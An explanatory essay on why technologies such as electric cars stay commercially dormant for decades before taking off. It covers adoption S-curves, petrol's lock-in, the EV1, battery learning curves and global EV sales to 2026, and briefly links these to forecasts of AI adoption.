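# Why technologies such as electric cars can go decades without a market and then spread quickly, and what this implies for forecasts of AI adoption

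## What does it mean for a technology to be commercially dormant?

Electric cars were on sale in the 1890s, but they began to take a large share of the world's car market only around 2020. For most of the time in between, hardly anyone bought one. Commercial dormancy is a period in which a technology is on sale, or could be, but has very few buyers. Fax machines, plasma televisions and electric bicycles were also dormant for decades. Dormancy ends with a takeoff, the first year of a large and lasting rise in sales.

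The same gap between a working technology and a widely used one complicates forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). Forecasters may misjudge how close wide use is if they look only at how much people use AI today, or expect wide use too soon if they look only at what AI can do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI methods, the products built on them and the adoption of those products progress on different timescales.

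### Four timelines

Someone who says that electric cars "arrived" in a particular year could be referring to their performance, their cost, their share of new cars, or their share of all cars on the road. These changed at quite different times.

Figures in the US Department of Energy's *The History of the Electric Car* (2014) roughly trace how performance improved. William Morrison built the first successful American electric car around 1890, a six-seater with a top speed of 14 miles an hour. Electric vehicles of the 1970s usually topped out at 45 miles an hour and went about 40 miles on a charge. Many of the petrol models that carmakers converted to electric power in the 1990s could go 60 miles on a charge, and General Motors' purpose-built EV1 could go 80. In 2006 the start-up Tesla Motors announced a sports car that would go more than 200. Progress was uneven, and the department describes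 the thirty years or so after 1935 as a time of little advance. But the biggest step in range came well over a decade before worldwide sales began to grow quickly.

Price changed separately from performance, and it matters relative to the price of the rival product. In 1912 an electric roadster cost $1,750 and a petrol car $650. The EV1 drove well enough to win a cult following, but it cost so much to build that General Motors dropped it in 2001. Battery costs halved in the four years to 2014, but the United States still had only about 234,000 plug-in cars on the road that year.

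The other two timelines are easy to confuse because both are percentages. Sales share is the share of new purchases, and stock share is the share of all units in use. Figures from the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that tracks energy markets, show how far apart they can be. The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) gives these for 2025, counting plug-in hybrids as electric:

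| | Electric share of new cars | Electric share of cars in use |
|---|---|---|
| World | 25% | about 5% |
| Europe | 28% | about 5% |
| China | almost 55% | about 13% |
| Norway | about 97% | more than a third |

Electric cars' share of the fleet lags their share of sales mostly because cars last a long time. The IEA's figures for China imply a fleet of roughly 340 million cars and sales of about 24 million a year, so even if every new car sold there were electric from now on, replacing the fleet would take about 14 years. Oil demand depends on the whole fleet, so it changes more slowly than the sales share when buyers switch to electric cars.

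Either share can mislead when the whole market is tiny. The Department of Energy puts electric cars at around a third of all vehicles on American roads in 1900. This presumably includes only motor vehicles, since most Americans still traveled by horse. Electric cars were therefore far from mass adoption, despite their large share of a very small market. Their long dormancy came later, and by 1935 they had all but disappeared.

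### Invention, first sale, takeoff and diffusion

To say how long a technology lay dormant, one needs a start date and an end date, and researchers put both in different places.

Ortt and Schoormans (2004), in *The pattern of development and diffusion of breakthrough communication technologies*, define an invention as the first demonstration of a technical breakthrough. They treat the first use with a commercial purpose as the first commercial sale, which excludes pilot projects. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a technology, while diffusion is the technology's spread through a population.

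Even "first sale" is hard to define. *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2016) separates the first prototype, the first commercial application and the first model that led to continuing series production. The prototypes and first applications of wind power and electric bicycles date from the 1890s, but series production started almost a century later, in Denmark for wind power and in China for electric bicycles. Electric bicycles took 35 years to get established if the period runs from series production until 2.5% of potential users had adopted them, and 114 years if it runs from the earliest plausible start to the latest plausible end. Across all 16 technologies studied, the average is 22 years by the first measure and 75 by the second.

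The end date is also hard to determine. Golder and Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly?*, date takeoff to the first year in which a product's percentage sales growth crosses a threshold. The threshold is higher for products with small sales, because a product that goes from 1,000 buyers to 3,000 may just have had a good year. Their rule correctly identified the takeoff for over 90% of the household products they studied. The 2.5% mark that Bento and Wilson use is simpler and needs less data, but a technology can pass it gradually, so the two methods may give different years.

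A temporary rise can also pass a growth test. New Zealand's electric car sales fell by 70% in 2024, after the government removed a purchase discount. This is why the definition of takeoff includes the word "lasting", and why nobody can be entirely sure of a takeoff in the year it happens.

### Three kinds of dormancy

A technology can lack a market because nobody sells it, because it sells only in a niche, or because a company launched it for the mass market and failed. The fax went through all three. It was first patented in 1843, but according to Ortt and Schoormans, the first commercial service, between Lyon and Paris, opened only in 1863. The fax was then used in niches, such as sending pictures between newspaper offices and weather charts to ships. In the late 1930s, newspapers and their radio stations tried to broadcast printed news to fax receivers in people's homes, with little success.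 The fax finally took off in Japan around 1960. The rival telex machine could send only a limited set of characters, which made it useless for Japanese writing, while the fax could send anything on the page. European businesses followed about a decade later.

Two products from the early 1960s show how differently the waiting time can divide up. Ortt and Egyedi, in *Do Pre-existing Standards and Regulations Hamper or Stimulate the Development and Diffusion*, date the first demonstration of the cellular phone to 1962 and its first sale to 1983, with large-scale diffusion starting that same year. So it spent 21 years with nothing on sale and no time at all with weak sales. Part of the reason was that AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, had little interest in competing with its own landlines, and the American regulator was slow to release radio spectrum. Plasma screens went from invention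 in 1964 to first sale in 1971, and then sold in small numbers for 30 years. (The averages for the fifty products in the study are 12.5 years before the first sale and 7.5 after it.)

These situations give a forecaster different evidence. When nothing is on sale, there are no sales figures to extrapolate, and buyers' interest is untested. The mobile phone looked completely dormant in 1982. Niche sales show that the product works for somebody, though often for a purpose unlike the eventual one; early telephones served as burglar alarms and as toys for adults. A failed launch is harder to interpret. It is evidence against one product at one price, but a forecaster in 1940 could easily have taken a failed fax launch as evidence against the fax in general.

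The electric car has fallen into different categories at different times. After 1935, few were for sale. In 1975, the US Postal Service tested electric delivery jeeps, a niche use. The EV1 is perhaps the closest example of a failed launch, although its high production costs gave it little chance of reaching a mass market.

People apply the label "dormant" in hindsight. Ortt and Schoormans argue that the erratic records of newer products such as interactive television do not contradict the usual pattern of diffusion, since those products may still be in the erratic period before takeoff. They may be right, but the same argument could be made about any product that failed. Mechanical television never got out of that period, and Ortt and Egyedi note that electronic television replaced it before it could spread. Bento and Wilson selected only technologies that eventually reached a mass market.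 These studies are evidence that successful technologies often had a long dormancy, but they provide very little evidence of how often dormant technologies succeed.

### The S-curve

Once a technology does spread, a chart of its share over time usually looks like a stretched letter S. The classic study is Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, which fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid seed corn, a higher-yielding type of seed, across American states and farming districts. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

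s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(-k(t - t0)))

Here s(t) is the share at time t, t0 is the time when the share reaches one half, and k sets how steep the curve is. The share grows at a rate of k × s × (1 − s), so growth is slow when few people have the product or few are without it, and fastest when half have it.

To find how long a given rise takes, it helps to turn shares into odds, s/(1 − s). On a logistic curve the logarithm of the odds goes up by exactly k each year. Take k = 0.5 a year:

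- From 1% to 10%, the odds go from 1:99 to 1:9, an elevenfold rise. The natural logarithm of 11 is 2.40, and 2.40/0.5 gives about 4.8 years.
- From 10% to 90%, the odds go from 1:9 to 9:1, which is 81-fold. The logarithm is 4.39, giving about 8.8 years.

The formula matches the figure in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960), which gives 8 years for adoption to rise from 12% to 88% at a slope of 0.5.

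Some apparent dormancy is just what steady percentage growth looks like from a very low base. If adoption follows an S-curve and starts out growing at around 65% a year, it takes 14 years to go from 0.01% to 10%. Growth stays close to that rate for nearly all of that time, but on an ordinary chart the line looks flat for the first decade.

The formula also helps with the gap between sales share and stock share. Suppose the fleet stays the same size and every car lasts exactly 15 years. The stock share is then the average of the sales share over the past 15 years. If the sales share follows a logistic with k = 0.5, a sales share of 25% goes with a stock share of about 4%, and a sales share of 55% with about 11%. The real figures for the world and China are 5% and 13%, which is pretty close for such a crude model. (Corn has no such lag, because farmers buy hybrid seed afresh every year.)

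Real markets do not follow the logistic curve exactly. With k = 0.5, the curve rises fastest at the halfway mark, by 12.5 percentage points a year. Electric cars' share of sales in China rose by around 10 points a year from 2020 to 2024, but by only about 6 in 2025, just as it passed one half and should have been rising fastest. The IEA attributes part of the slowdown in Chinese sales to a pause in a trade-in subsidy.

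Some adoption curves never reach 100%. Griliches summarised each district's curve by its start date, slope and ceiling. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrid corn levelled off at roughly 30% to 60% of the acreage, because the better seed did not pay for itself on poor land.

The larger limitation is that the logistic describes growth but does not explain why it starts. The formula works just as well if t0 is moved by fifty years. Golder and Tellis point out that studies of diffusion frequently begin at the takeoff, which hides this problem by leaving out the dormant years. They also found that sales at takeoff jump by more than 400% on average. A logistic with k = 0.5 never grows by more than about 65% a year, so it cannot produce such a jump on its own.

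For hybrid corn, Griliches had to look outside the curve for the starting date. Parts of Iowa had 10% of their corn acreage in hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama reached that level only after 1948. For much of that delay, Alabama's farmers had no hybrids worth buying. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and seed companies went first to the places where they expected the most profit. Good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s.

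Four decades later, in the introduction to *R&D and Productivity*, Griliches (1998) wrote that time in the logistic curve was "essentially exogenous", meaning that the share rises because years pass and for no other stated reason. He was "not entirely happy" with that. In an appendix to his thesis, he had tried making the rate of adoption depend directly on profit, which rose as the seed got better and cheaper.

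## Why did electric cars lose to petrol cars and stay marginal for a century?

In the electric car's first thirty years in America, its share of car output fell from more than a third to almost nothing, which a logistic curve cannot describe because it only rises. Historians still disagree about what caused the decline, and the cause matters for explaining why electric cars then stayed marginal for so long. If the battery was the whole problem, a better one would have been enough to revive them, but if petrol cars got ahead partly by luck and then became entrenched, electric cars would have had to be much better than petrol cars to win buyers back.

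### The rise and fall

The US census of 1900 counted motor vehicles for the first time. Rhodes (2014), in *Car Wars*, gives the number of each type that factories made, and Foreman-Peck, in *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, adds their average value:

| | Number made | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | 1,681 | $682 |
| Electric | 1,575 | $1,822 |
| Petrol | 936 | $938 |

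These figures overstate the electric car's popularity. Kirsch and Mom (2002), in *Visions of Transportation*, point out that the figures include about 850 cabs of the Electric Vehicle Company (EVC), which was trying to run electric taxi fleets in the big American cities. Without the cabs, only about 725 electric vehicles remain, so petrol was probably already ahead among private buyers.

Petrol cars' lead then grew very fast. Robert Ebert (*Automotive History Review*, Society of Automotive Historians, 2017) puts electric cars at 6.57% of American output in 1904. That works out at about 1,425 cars, only slightly fewer than in 1900. Electric cars lost share mainly because petrol output had grown about twentyfold since 1900.

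The number of electric cars sold each year peaked later, in the early 1910s. The Baker company of Cleveland, which in 1906 advertised itself as the largest electric vehicle maker in the world, sold 400 electric cars in 1905 and made 800 in 1906. According to American Heritage's *Battery-Powered Cars*, a review of a history by the anthropologist Michael Schiffer, industry sales peaked at 6,500 a year. American factories were making several hundred thousand cars a year by then, so electric cars were less than 2% of output even at their peak. By the end of the First World War their share was below 0.2%.

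Baker merged with a local rival, Rauch & Lang, in 1915. In 1919 the merged firm reorganised into two divisions, one making electric industrial trucks and the other car bodies, and in 1920 it sold its electric car business. Electric vehicles survived in niches such as industrial trucks, forklifts, golf carts, city delivery trucks (into the 1920s) and, in Britain, milk floats, the small vans used for home milk deliveries. These vehicles mostly made short, predictable trips and could charge at a depot, so a short range hardly mattered.

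### Price, the starter and buyers' tastes

The Model T and the electric starter both helped petrol cars, but they came too late to explain why petrol won. Electric cars had already fallen below 7% of output by 1904. Henry Ford, who often gets the credit for petrol's victory, began selling the Model T in 1908 for about $850 and had cut the price to $600 by 1912. That year Cadillac began selling cars with an electric starter, which saved drivers from turning a heavy and sometimes dangerous crank by hand.

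The Model T and the starter can explain why electric cars lost their remaining niche. Sales of electric cars peaked around the time the starter appeared and collapsed within a few years. Foreman-Peck thinks the American market for electric cars disappeared once starters became standard and roads outside the cities improved.

Around 1900, price mattered less, because the buyers were rich. Rhodes describes them as mostly men who wanted to tour the countryside, and petrol cars were far better for that. Many women preferred electric cars, which were clean, quiet and easy to start, and Henry Ford's wife drove one. But men generally chose the family car. Schiffer argues that electric cars might have sold in the millions if middle-class women had had more money of their own, but this is hard to test. Electric cars sold well in New York, which had more women drivers than anywhere else, but the roads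 outside New York may also explain those sales, because they were so bad that few cars of any kind could use them.

### The battery

A kilogram of petrol holds about 12 kilowatt-hours of energy, 400 times as much as the roughly 0.03 in a kilogram of lead-acid battery. An electric motor wastes much less energy than a petrol engine, but even if it is four times as efficient, petrol still provides 100 times as much useful energy per kilogram.

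Early electric cars got around this by being light and slow. Estimates of their range vary: Foreman-Peck says the batteries of the late 1890s needed recharging every 16 miles, while Rhodes gives 40 to 60 miles on good, flat roads. In 1910 Baker's chief engineer drove 244.5 miles on one charge, but he averaged less than 13 miles an hour, and ordinary owners got only a fraction of that distance.

Short battery life may have been a bigger problem than range. Kirsch and Mom argue that this was true of electric cabs in Paris, and that doubling the battery's energy per kilogram would not have made the cabs profitable. Batteries needed replacing at least every other year. According to British figures from 1900, an electric two-seater cost almost twice as much per day to run as a small petrol car, even though the electric car's figure excluded depreciation.

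The prospect of a better battery may also have hurt sales of electric cars. In 1901 Thomas Edison announced that he was close to a battery breakthrough, but his battery did not properly reach the market until 1909. It was better than lead-acid batteries, but expensive and far from miraculous. The historian David Kirsch told Rhodes that many people who wanted an electric car had meanwhile bought a petrol car or no car at all.

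### Was petrol's win settled in advance?

Kirsch does not think so. He says that leading engineers in 1900 would have expected electric cars to be everywhere as soon as batteries improved, with smelly petrol cars filling a minor role. He thinks historians have read too much into the failure of the Electric Vehicle Company, which planned 12,000 cabs, built at most a couple of thousand and defaulted in 1907. The public blamed electric vehicles in general. Kirsch and Mom argue that the collapse was a defeat for the company's business model, in which a central company owned the vehicles and sold rides, as well as for the battery. They note that many petrol taxi firms in Paris and Berlin also failed, because their cars kept breaking down.

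This is a good reason not to treat EVC as a fair test of the electric car, but it is weak evidence that electric cars could have won the private market. Kirsch and Mom's own correction to the census suggests that private buyers were already leaning towards petrol before EVC failed.

Electricity supply provides a stronger case that the contest was open. The economic historians Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen studied it in a 2021 article in the journal *Nature Energy*, which they summarise in Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*. They used data on more than 36,000 car models that American firms produced between 1895 and 1942. They combined each model's specifications with information on local roads, petrol supply and electricity generation to build a statistical model of how carmakers decided which type of car to produce (Anthropocene's *Q*, 2021).

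One study found that electric cars cost more mainly because makers aimed them at wealthy buyers. Among cars with similar performance and features, electric and petrol models cost about the same. Makers of electric cars tended to be in counties where electricity had arrived early and generating capacity was growing fast. Electric models also did best in cities with many paved roads, because their heavy batteries performed poorly on rough ones.

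Taalbi and Nielsen then simulated what would have happened if the electricity grid had reached its 1917 or 1922 level in 1902, 15 or 20 years early. Electric cars would probably have beaten petrol cars, especially in cities. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, gives their share as 68–79% if the grid had developed 20 years earlier. Taalbi and Nielsen think the most plausible outcome is a split, with electric cars used in cities and petrol cars used for touring and in the countryside.

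I would trust the direction of this result more than its size.

The data cover the models that manufacturers offered, which can differ a lot from what people bought. Scientific American's *Motor Vehicles, 1914* lists 320 petrol models and 60 electric ones for January 1914. Electric cars were 16% of these models but less than 2% of output at the time.

Comparing Germany with Britain gives a rough check on whether a better electricity supply encouraged electric cars. In 1905 Berlin used five times as much electricity per head as London. By Foreman-Peck's count, 12 of the 94 German firms that started making cars between 1895 and 1904 chose electric power (13%), compared with 20 of 334 in Britain (6%). The better supply may well have helped, but 80 of the 94 German firms still chose petrol.

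### How lock-in works

Electric cars did not come back when electricity eventually reached almost every American home. Taalbi and Nielsen attribute this to lock-in, in which an established technology keeps its market because infrastructure, skills and suppliers have grown up around it. They think petrol cars were locked in by the 1910s, but most American households still had poor electricity or none in the early 1930s.

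The economist W. Brian Arthur described the general mechanism in 1989. In his model, a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. Applied to cars, each buyer compares two sums:

value of a petrol car = p + r × (petrol cars already sold)

value of an electric car = e + r × (electric cars already sold)

Here p and e are how much the buyer likes each car on its own merits, and r is the benefit from each earlier sale. Suppose city drivers rate electric cars at 10 and petrol cars at 6, country drivers do the opposite, and every thousand cars sold adds 1 to the value of that type. While sales are roughly level, each group buys the car that suits it. But buyers arrive in random order. If a run of country drivers puts petrol more than 4,000 cars ahead, city drivers start buying petrol cars too, and petrol's lead only grows from then on. An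 early run of city drivers could have done the same for electric cars. The technology that wins may even be the one that would have been worse in the long run.

Early sales of petrol cars made later buyers more likely to choose petrol too. More petrol cars on the road made it profitable to open filling stations along the highways, and gave mechanics a reason to learn about petrol engines. Carmakers had more money for engine research, and oil companies had more reason to look for oil and to refine it cheaply. The economist Richard Nelson, whom Rhodes quotes, adds that people who learned to drive in their parents' petrol car tended to buy one themselves. Carmaking rose from eighth to third place among American manufacturing industries between 1914 and 1919, according to the Census Bureau's *Fourteenth Census of the United States, Manufactures* (1922).

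Most of these benefits come from outside the car industry. *Escaping lock-in* (Cowan and Hultén, 1996), a study of electric cars, argues that earlier work concentrated on feedback within single industries and neglected feedback between them. *Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) adds government institutions, which develop together with the technology.

### Was it lock-in or just a bad battery?

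Foreman-Peck argues that lock-in does not explain petrol's original win. Petrol won in the United States, Britain, France and Germany before mass production gave it any advantage of scale. If steam had had an even chance in each country, it would have had only about a 6% chance of losing in all four (0.5 to the fourth power). The Locomobile steam car also outsold every petrol car of its day, but this early lead did not stop steam from declining.

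The 6% figure is right only if the four contests were independent, and they were not entirely. American engineers read European journals and imported European cars, and in 1905 Henry Ford studied a part from a crashed French car to find out what steel it contained. Still, the timing is evidence against the view that petrol won by chance. Petrol also had a head start that owed little to luck, since shops across the country already sold petrol and kerosene in 1900.

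Lock-in more plausibly explains why electric cars stayed marginal afterwards, but poor batteries are a simpler possible explanation. Lead-acid batteries remained heavy and short-lived for decades, so electric cars might have failed even without petrol's advantage in filling stations. The economist Stephen Margolis takes roughly this view, arguing that entrepreneurs will bring about a switch once its benefits clearly exceed its costs.

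The two explanations can be combined. In the example above, suppose the benefit from earlier sales levels off at 20, because a fourth filling station in a small town adds little. City drivers then value a petrol car at 26, so an electric car with hardly any earlier sales has to be worth more than 26 to them on its own merits, up from 6. Lock-in therefore delays the switch to electric cars until batteries are much better, but doesn't prevent it.

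The niches where electric vehicles survived suggest that the battery was a large part of the problem. Electric forklifts and milk floats also competed with petrol engines, which had cheap fuel and mechanics who knew them, but they did well because a heavy battery and a short range were acceptable for their work. British milk floats spread after the national grid brought electricity prices down in the 1930s, long after petrol vehicles had taken over the roads.

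### The revivals

Cowan and Hultén list several ways out of lock-in, including a crisis in the existing technology, regulation, niche markets and technological breakthroughs. Air pollution in the 1960s and the oil crisis of the 1970s were crises of a sort for petrol cars, and engineers responded with new electric cars, most of which never got beyond prototypes. In 1979 Chrysler and General Electric built two examples of the ETV-1, which had a claimed top speed of 65 miles an hour and a range of 70 to 120 miles but still ran on lead-acid batteries. Rising oil prices had made petrol cars more expensive to run but had not improved batteries, and interest faded when oil became cheap again.

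The next push for electric cars came from regulation. In 1990 California's air pollution regulator, the California Air Resources Board, ordered the largest carmakers to make zero-emission cars 2% of their sales in the state by 1998, 5% by 2001 and 10% by 2003. In practice, that meant battery cars. The carmakers fought the rule, and in 1996 the board dropped the quotas for the years before 2003. Carmakers later sued, and in 2003 the board rewrote the rule so that they could comply largely with hybrids and other low-emission cars.

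General Motors had shown an electric prototype called the Impact shortly before the board adopted the mandate. It became the EV1, a two-seater. GM built 1,117 of them from 1996 to 1999, 660 of the first version and 457 of the second. On the official test of the time, the car went 78 miles with lead-acid batteries and 142 with the nickel-metal hydride batteries available in the second version. Under a later, stricter version of the test, its range was 55 and 105 miles respectively. The first lead-acid pack held about as much energy as half a gallon of petrol.

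Drivers could only lease an EV1, at first for roughly $400 to $550 a month, with no right to buy the car at the end. When the leases ran out, GM took the cars back, gave a few to museums and crushed most of the rest, although some drivers had asked to keep theirs.

### Did General Motors kill the EV1?

The 2006 documentary *Who Killed the Electric Car?* made the crushed cars famous and examined the roles of carmakers, oil companies and governments. GM had a motive to end the programme, because while the mandate was in force, a popular electric car would have been evidence that carmakers could meet it. GM also controlled the supply, so the small number of EV1s on the road is a poor measure of how many people wanted one.

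*Public policy, industrial innovation, and the zero-emission vehicle* (Eisler, 2021) gives some support to both sides. GM and Toyota wanted nickel-metal hydride batteries from the company Ovonic, but they worried that the mandate would make Ovonic too powerful, and they tried to control its technology as well as use it. The engineering difficulties were also real, because Ovonic had developed the battery for consumer electronics and had to adapt it to power a car.

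Toyota leased or sold 1,484 electric versions of its small RAV4 SUV in California from 1997 to 2003, and let many drivers buy their cars. Almost 500 were still in use there in 2012. So GM did not have to crush the EV1, and a good nickel-metal hydride car could last. But Toyota did not find a mass market either, and Honda stopped after about 300 of its own electric cars.

These companies were all subject to the mandate, so they had a reason to make demand look weak. Even so, anyone who holds the suppression theory has to explain why no outsider took the opportunity. An outsider would have had to use the same batteries, and even GM, with its experience and suppliers, could not build the EV1 at a price that ordinary buyers would pay. GM's decisions probably deprived a few thousand enthusiasts of their cars and may have set back battery development by some years, but they are unlikely to have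 stopped a takeoff in the 1990s.

The failures made a lasting impression on the industry. In 2014, Rhodes quoted Bill Reinert, a retired manager of Toyota's advanced technology group, who still predicted that the market for electric cars would remain small.

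## What made electric car sales rise so fast after 2010?

When Bill Reinert predicted in 2014 that the market for electric cars would stay small, about one new car in 250 worldwide was electric. By 2025, one in four was. Much of the improvement that made this growth possible had already happened by 2014, and carmakers had paid for very little of it.

### Phones and laptops paid for the battery

Lithium-ion cells went on sale in 1991, and their first big customers were makers of camcorders, mobile phones and laptops. These companies could afford cells that were too expensive for cars because each device needed so little battery capacity. A phone battery holds roughly a hundredth of a kilowatt-hour, so at $1,000 per kilowatt-hour it costs about $10. A car with a 60-kilowatt-hour battery would need $60,000 worth of the same cells. Electronics makers also wanted cells that were small and light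 for the energy they held, and electric cars had lacked such cells since the 1890s.

Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, combined 25 overlapping data series into a price history of lithium-ion cells. After inflation, the price per kilowatt-hour has fallen by about 97% since 1991. It fell by an average of 13% a year between 1992 and 2016. At that rate, it would have dropped by more than 90% by 2010, when carmakers sold fewer than 10,000 electric cars worldwide. The cells also came to store more energy in the same space. If the price is adjusted for this improvement, it fell by 17% a year.

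Electric cars barely sold in the 2000s, but batteries, their most important component, kept improving. Electric car sales reflected almost none of this progress. The sports car that Tesla announced in 2006 ran on nearly 7,000 small cylindrical cells of the kind found in laptops.

Carmakers need cells assembled into packs, with casing, wiring and cooling. Colin McKerracher of the research firm BloombergNEF, which surveys battery prices every year, puts the average pack price at $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $108 in 2025. At those prices, the pack for a 60-kilowatt-hour car would have cost about $88,000 in 2010 and about $6,500 in 2025.

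Some of the latest fall in battery prices may reflect thin profit margins more than cheaper manufacturing. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the fall partly to Chinese factories making more cells than their home market needs and competing fiercely on sales. Another reason was a shift to lithium iron phosphate, a cheaper battery chemistry. These packs averaged $81 per kilowatt-hour, compared with $128 for packs that use nickel, manganese and cobalt.

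Kothari reports in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that the average pack price rose by 5% in 2026, to $117. This was only the second increase since the survey began in 2010. The survey restates old prices in current dollars, so the 2025 price used for comparison is $111, not $108. Prices rose by only 2% for electric car packs, to $104, but by 23% for stationary storage packs, which power grids and data centres were buying in large numbers. Tariffs and a shift to local production raised North American prices by 16%, while European prices fell by 4%. Evelina Stoikou, who leads BloombergNEF's battery research, told Kothari that prices should keep falling in the coming years, though less steeply than before.

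### Wright's law

Many battery forecasts rely on Wright's law, also called the learning curve. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, proposed that the cost of building a given aeroplane falls in a regular way as the factory builds more of them. In its general form, the law holds that unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production:

C = C0 × (Q/Q0)^(-b)

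Q is the total number of units ever made, and C is the cost of a unit at that total. C0 is the cost of a unit when the total was Q0, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. When the total doubles from Q0, Q/Q0 is 2, so the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(-b).

For lithium-ion cells of all shapes, Ziegler and Trancik estimate that the cost falls by about 20% each time total production doubles, which makes b about 0.32. If cells cost $1,000 per kilowatt-hour when the world has made a million of them, they will cost $800 after two million and $640 after four million. After ten doublings, when the total is just over a billion cells, they will cost $107. The first doubling takes a million more cells and saves $200 per kilowatt-hour, while the tenth takes more than 500 million and saves $27. Costs therefore tend to fall fastest while a product is young and its output can double every year or two.

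Earlier estimates of this percentage for lithium-ion cells ranged from 14% to 30%. Ziegler and Trancik extended the price trends in the data behind those estimates. Depending on the data, the projected date for cells to reach $75 per kilowatt-hour ranged from 2009 to 2027, and the date for $20 ranged from 2015 to 2042. The results varied partly because researchers had mixed cells of different shapes (cylindrical cells are cheaper), but the choice of years also changed the result, even within a single dataset. A forecaster who used the right formula with slightly wrong data could easily have been off by a decade.

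### Does making more batteries make them cheaper?

If making more electric cars lowers their cost, a government subsidy today also makes later cars cheaper. If costs would fall over time anyway, the subsidy only gets some people to buy earlier, at a higher price.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested Wright's law and several other formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each formula to the data up to some past year and compared its predictions with later costs. Wright's law did best, but a plain time trend, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year, did almost as well. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction.

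The reason is that the output of most of these products grew at a fairly steady percentage rate. Suppose that cost falls at a rate m purely because time passes, and cumulative production grows at a rate g:

C ∝ e^(-mt) and Q ∝ e^(gt), so C ∝ Q^(-m/g)

This is Wright's law with b = m/g, even though production had no effect on cost. For lithium-ion cells, a 13% annual fall in cost corresponds to m = 0.14. With b = 0.32, the two laws give the same costs if cumulative production grows by about 54% a year. Nobody can tell them apart while growth stays near that pace.

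A product whose output rose sharply and then collapsed for reasons unrelated to its cost would separate these explanations. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found many such products in American military production during the Second World War. Ford was building 400 M-20 armoured cars a month by September 1943. Output had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour per vehicle kept falling. This counts against the idea that high monthly output made the vehicles cheaper, but it fits both accumulated experience and the passing of time.

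Lafond and colleagues pooled data on many products to separate the effects of experience and time, and concluded that the two mattered about equally. Time accounted for 33% of the improvement in labour productivity at shipyards, aircraft plants and Ford, 60% of the fall in unit cost across more than 500 military products, and 54% of the fall in contract prices.

That is probably the best available evidence that buying more of something makes it cheaper, but it has two weaknesses. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappears if the analysis gives each product category its own time trend. Wartime factories also mostly repeated fixed designs, while battery makers keep changing theirs. If the split for batteries is roughly even, subsidies and mandates made batteries cheap some years sooner, but much of the price fall would have happened without them.

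### Electric car sales from 2010 to 2026

The figures below are for the whole world and include plug-in hybrids. Those for the early years are approximate.

| Year | Electric cars sold | Share of new cars |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 8,000 | 0.01% |
| 2011 | 50,000 | 0.07% |
| 2012 | 120,000 | 0.2% |
| 2013 | 200,000 | 0.3% |
| 2014 | 320,000 | 0.4% |
| 2015 | 550,000 | 0.7% |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 0.9% |
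| 2017 | 1.2 million | 1.4% |
| 2018 | 2.0 million | 2.4% |
| 2019 | 2.1 million | 2.5% |
| 2020 | 3 million | 4% |
| 2021 | 6.5 million | 9% |
| 2022 | 10 million | 14% |
| 2023 | 14 million | 18% |
| 2024 | 17 million | 22% |
| 2025 | over 20 million | 25% |

The best candidate for the takeoff year is 2021, when sales more than doubled. Sales had taken a decade to rise from almost nothing to 3 million cars a year, but according to the IEA, they then grew by about 3.5 million every year for five years. Because the yearly gain stayed about the same, percentage growth slowed from over 100% in 2021 to 20% in 2025.

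The rise in share looks much less abrupt when measured by k, the steepness of the logistic curve, which averaged about 0.4 a year both from 2012 to 2020 and from 2020 to 2025. Sales stalled in 2019 and more than caught up in 2021, but over the whole period the takeoff mostly continued growth that had been under way since the share was a fraction of a percent.

Electric cars' share of car sales has risen more suddenly in individual countries than worldwide. In Türkiye it went from just over 1% in 2022 to over 20% in 2025, and in the Philippines from almost zero to almost 10% in a single year. Norway had already passed 50% in 2019. The global curve is smoother than most national ones because sales take off in different years in different countries.

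Worldwide electric car sales fell to about 3.9 million in the first quarter of 2026, 8% below a year earlier, mainly because China and the United States had cut their support. Sales recovered in the second quarter. The IEA's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026) puts them 35% above the first quarter and 4% above the second quarter of 2025, or about 5.3 million. Unit sales for the first half of the year were still slightly down, but electric cars' share of all car sales edged up to 24% because total car sales fell by around 5%.

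The IEA expects full-year electric car sales to grow by around 10%, or roughly 2 million cars, and to reach 29% of all car sales. If that is right, annual gains will have fallen from the 3.5 million cars of recent years. In China, electric sales are about level with 2025, but their share is above 60% because people there are buying far fewer cars of any kind.

### Batteries and government policy

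Electric cars took off in so many countries in the same decade because batteries got cheaper. But their share of new car sales in 2025 was 97% in Norway, 10% in the United States and under 3% in Japan. Most of that difference comes from policy, prices and the local car industry rather than battery costs, since all three countries could buy cells from the same few Asian suppliers.

Norway started early, exempting electric cars from its purchase tax in the 1990s and from value-added tax in 2001. Its taxes on petrol cars are so high that the exemptions removed much of the price gap between petrol and electric cars. This approach is expensive for governments. According to the IEA, Norway, Denmark and Türkiye, which all rely on large tax exemptions, accounted for less than 15% of electric car sales in Europe's 15 largest markets in 2025 but over 75% of the government support.

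China's big push began in 2009 with a programme to put electric buses, taxis and official cars in selected cities. It added subsidies for private buyers in 2010 and a purchase-tax exemption in 2014. Since 2018 China has also required carmakers to make enough electric cars or buy credits from rivals that do. Shanghai gave electric cars free licence plates, while a plate for a petrol car could cost over $10,000 at auction.

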